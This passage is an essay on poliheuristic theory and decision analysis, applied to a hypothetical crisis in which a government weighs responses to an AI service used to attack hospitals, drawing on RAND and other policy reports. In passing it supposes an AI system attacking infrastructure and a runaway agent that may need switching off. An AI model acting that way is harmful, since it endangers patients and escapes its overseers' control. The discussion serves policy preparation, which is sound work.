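Economists traditionally assume that a rational person chooses the option with the best expected result. *Bounded Rationality*, an encyclopedia entry, explains that others, following the American scholar Herbert Simon, have looked for accounts that fit the information and mental capacity people actually have. Mintz's poliheuristic theory draws on both traditions. It holds that leaders use heuristics, or mental shortcuts, to narrow their options before calculating which is best.

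Mintz describes a procedure for analysing a leader's decision. The analyst lists the options, such as doing nothing, sanctions, containment and force, and considers the military, economic, political and diplomatic consequences of each. The analyst can rate these consequences from −10 to +10 and weight each kind by importance from 0 to 10. Doing nothing under attack might get a political rating of −8 or −9 if the leader would probably lose the next election as a result.

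The leader first drops options with very bad political ratings. She then picks the remaining option with the best overall result, or the one that does best on whatever matters most to her. Mintz calls the first step noncompensatory, because no military or diplomatic advantage can make up for the political damage. The decisive consideration is usually political but need not be, according to Mintz (2004), in *How Do Leaders Make Decisions?*

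Suppose the prime minister in the hospital example refuses any option that could cost her more than 12 units at home. That rules out disruption, which would cost 15 if the suspicion were wrong. When p is 90 per cent, she therefore chooses the joint restriction, which has an expected cost of 52.5, 13 units more than the 39.5 expected from disruption.

The same limit also rules out standing aside, because she would lose 20 units at home if the attack came. Only the joint restriction is left, so she chooses it whatever an investigation finds. This fits Mintz's account, in which leaders avoid inaction when the public strongly opposes it.

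Whether she applies the limit to the worst case or to the average makes a large difference. When p is 90 per cent, the expected cost of disruption at home is only 6 units, well within her limit of 12. If she applied that limit to the average, it would never exclude the option with the lowest overall cost. An analyst predicting her choice has to know which she means, and she may not have thought about it.

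### Evidence for Mintz's theory, and doubts about it

Researchers have applied the theory to many real decisions, including President Eisenhower's refusal to use force to save the French garrison at Dien Bien Phu in Vietnam, President Carter's attempt to rescue American hostages in Iran, and choices by Chinese, Pakistani and Syrian leaders. Mintz also reports that he and David Brulé examined data on American uses of force since the Second World War and found strong support for the theory's claim about passive options.

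Experiments can test the process more directly, because researchers can watch people look for information. *The Poliheuristic Theory of Political Decision-Making* (Tal-Shir, Redd and Mintz, 2017) explains that, if the theory is right, people should compare all the options on one consideration before going on to the next, ignore some of the information, and be influenced by the order in which they see it. In a 1997 experiment, Mintz and three colleagues used software called Decision Board, which hides information in a grid and records which boxes a participant opens. They compared people who had all the options from the start with people who received some of them later.

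In 2004 Mintz published an experiment testing the theory on high-ranking military officers in familiar and unfamiliar situations. Another experiment that year, by Eben Christensen and Steven Redd, compared the theory with the idea that officials' advice reflects the interests of their own departments. Mintz considers these tests, together with statistical and formal work, strong evidence for the theory. But participants in an experiment don't risk losing an election, so these experiments are better evidence of how people search for information than of how much political damage a president will tolerate.

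The limit may also vary. Keller and Yang (2008), in *Leadership Style, Decision Context, and the Poliheuristic Theory of Decision Making*, used an experiment to study how a leader's style and the situation influence decisions. Kai Oppermann argued in 2014 that the theory's first step depends on how much the public cares about the issue. If so, a leader might rule out options at once after an attack on hospitals but weigh everything more evenly in an obscure dispute over an AI model's licence.

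Raymond Dacey and Lisa Carlson criticised parts of the theory in a formal analysis in 2004. Another problem is that historians usually know which option the leader chose before they rate the options, so they can easily conclude that an option was politically unacceptable just because the leader rejected it. Mintz does say what would refute the theory, for instance evidence that leaders let advantages of one kind make up for disadvantages of another, but such evidence is hard to find in the records of a cabinet meeting.

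Many decisions also fit both accounts. In the hospital example, a prime minister who adds up all the costs and one who discards options first both choose the joint restriction at any p between 13 and 76 per cent. Researchers could distinguish the two accounts only in a case where a leader gives up a clearly better option.

A leader can sometimes make an unacceptable option acceptable instead of discarding it. Kennedy expected voters to dislike his missile trade with Khrushchev, but he made it anyway and kept it secret. Leaving a decision to an independent regulator, as British ministers did with Grok, might also make an option acceptable without the need for secrecy.

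### How other assumptions change the answer

Deaths, votes and allied trust have no common unit, so they cannot be added together. A minister who says that losing an ally's trust is as bad as a week without hospital computers has made a political judgement, even if it appears in the table as a number. Ministers could disclose that judgement and check whether a different one would change the decision.

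Governments also have to ask whose costs count. A lost election is a cost to the prime minister but perhaps not to the country, and citizens might reasonably want her to ignore it when lives are at stake. But lost support may reflect real objections to the policy, and it can make a long restriction impossible to sustain.

The next table changes one assumption at a time in the hospital example.

| Change | The joint restriction is cheapest from | Disruption is cheapest above |
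|---|---|---|
| None | 13% | 76% |
| Allied costs count for nothing | 13% | 60% |
| Allied costs count double | 12% | 87% |
| Costs at home count for nothing | 9% | 72.5% |
| Disruption works half the time, not four times in five | 13% | Never |
| Disruption adds a 1% risk of a war costing 1,000 units | 13% | 87% |
| Consultation halves disruption's allied costs | 13% | 67% |
| Allies refuse to join the restriction | 22% | 52% |

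Costs depend heavily on whether a measure works. Voters and allies who would forgive a successful operation may object strongly to a failed one. The figure of 35 for disrupting a real threat could be the average of two costs, 20 if the disruption succeeds and 95 if it fails, weighted by an 80 per cent chance of success. If the chance were only 50 per cent, the average would rise to 57.5, slightly more than the restriction's 57. Disruption would then never be the option with the lowest cost, even if the government were certain of the danger.

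A small chance of disaster can also outweigh everything else. RAND's *Adversarial artificial intelligence* (2026), a study for the British foreign ministry, examines how attacks on AI systems in armed forces or critical infrastructure may affect credibility, escalation, trust and attribution. If the servers in the example also supported the other country's air defences, its generals might think the disruption was the start of a war. Nobody can estimate that risk precisely, but leaving it out of the comparison means treating it as zero.

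### Avoiding a certain loss

Even a leader who accepts all the cost estimates may not choose the option with the lowest average cost. *Political Leadership and Decision Analysis* (Brulé, Mintz and DeRouen, 2013) reviews several models of decision-making, including prospect theory. According to this theory, people judge results as gains or losses from a starting point and mind losses more than they enjoy equal gains. They also tend to take risks to avoid a certain loss.

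When p is 20 per cent, the joint restriction has an expected cost of 21 units, compared with 28 for standing aside. But the restriction is certain to cost at least 12 units, while standing aside has an 80 per cent chance of costing nothing. A leader who hates certain losses may therefore stand aside. She may also worry more about harm she causes than about harm she fails to prevent, because a business that loses its AI service will know that her decision caused it.

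The starting point for weighing the costs can change during a crisis. If the AI system has already attacked one hospital and the government has lost popularity, the prime minister may gamble on disrupting the system to win that popularity back. A calculation made in advance cannot prevent this, but it gives her advisers a reason to ask what has changed besides her popularity.

### Allies who can answer

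The calculation treats allies' reactions as fixed, but a government can consult its allies before it acts. If consultation halved the allied costs of disruption, the government could justify disruption at 67 per cent instead of 76. Allies may also have evidence that raises or lowers p. But consultation takes time and increases the number of people who could leak the operation.

Governments are poorly prepared to weigh these costs quickly. RAND's *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Societal Warfare Games* reports on seven games held between June 2025 and April 2026, in which China exploited Americans' anger about AI before physically attacking AI infrastructure. The players struggled to identify the attacker and choose a response soon enough to be useful. RAND concludes that the United States and its allies could respond better by deciding together who was responsible and what to do, but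 still lack the means to coordinate.

Smaller countries may need such arrangements more. Chatham House's *In the face of growing AI cyber threats* (2026) argues that earlier cyber crises show middle powers are stronger when they work together. Suppose allies refuse to join the restriction in the hospital example, and it leaves 90 units of direct harm instead of 50. The restriction is then the least harmful option only if p is between about 22 and 52 per cent. A government without partners therefore has less reason to choose the moderate option, and more reason either to do nothing or to take a dangerous risk.

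### Questions instead of a total

A government can organise the decision without reducing it to numbers. *Facing the Artificial Intelligence–Cyber Nexus* (Hodgson, Horton and Malone, 2025), a framework for American policymakers, provides guiding questions on possible action in seven areas: the private sector, diplomacy, law enforcement, finance, commerce, the military and intelligence. It is meant to help them prepare for AI systems that can plan and carry out cyberattacks, and was written when nobody knew exactly what such systems would be able to do or how soon.

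Given that uncertainty, officials do better to ask questions than to invent figures. The questions also make it harder to leave out a department whose help the government will need. In 2016, the White House left the Treasury out of its early discussions on Russia. In the hospital example, officials who ask about commerce might learn that chips reach the operator through an ally, and those who ask about law enforcement might find an option missing from the table, such as arresting the people who run the service.

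Ministers who have answered all the framework's questions still have to choose what to do. If diplomats advise waiting and the military advises acting, the framework does not specify how much weight to give each concern. Ministers can first use the questions to identify the options and their likely costs, then make a rough calculation to see which disagreements affect the result. The framework also deals mainly with malicious attackers, so officials facing a runaway agent would need to add their own questions, starting with whether the developer can switch it off.

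Governments could agree on some thresholds before a crisis, when ministers are less tempted to adjust the numbers to support the option they favour. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (2026) considers when AI systems create an intolerable cyber risk and how to identify that point before the harm becomes widespread. It looks closely at phishing, in which attackers trick people with false messages. However, an attacker who learns of a fixed threshold may stay just below it.

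Hodgson and colleagues also recommend more crisis exercises, more AI expertise in government, careful use of AI in cyber defence, and stronger critical infrastructure. Stronger infrastructure changes the costs being compared. If better backups cut the direct harm from a real attack by 60 per cent whichever option the government chose, standing aside would have the lowest cost when p was below about 18 per cent, and disruption only when p was above about 94 per cent. Backups also help whoever the attacker is, so a government can pay for them without estimating p.
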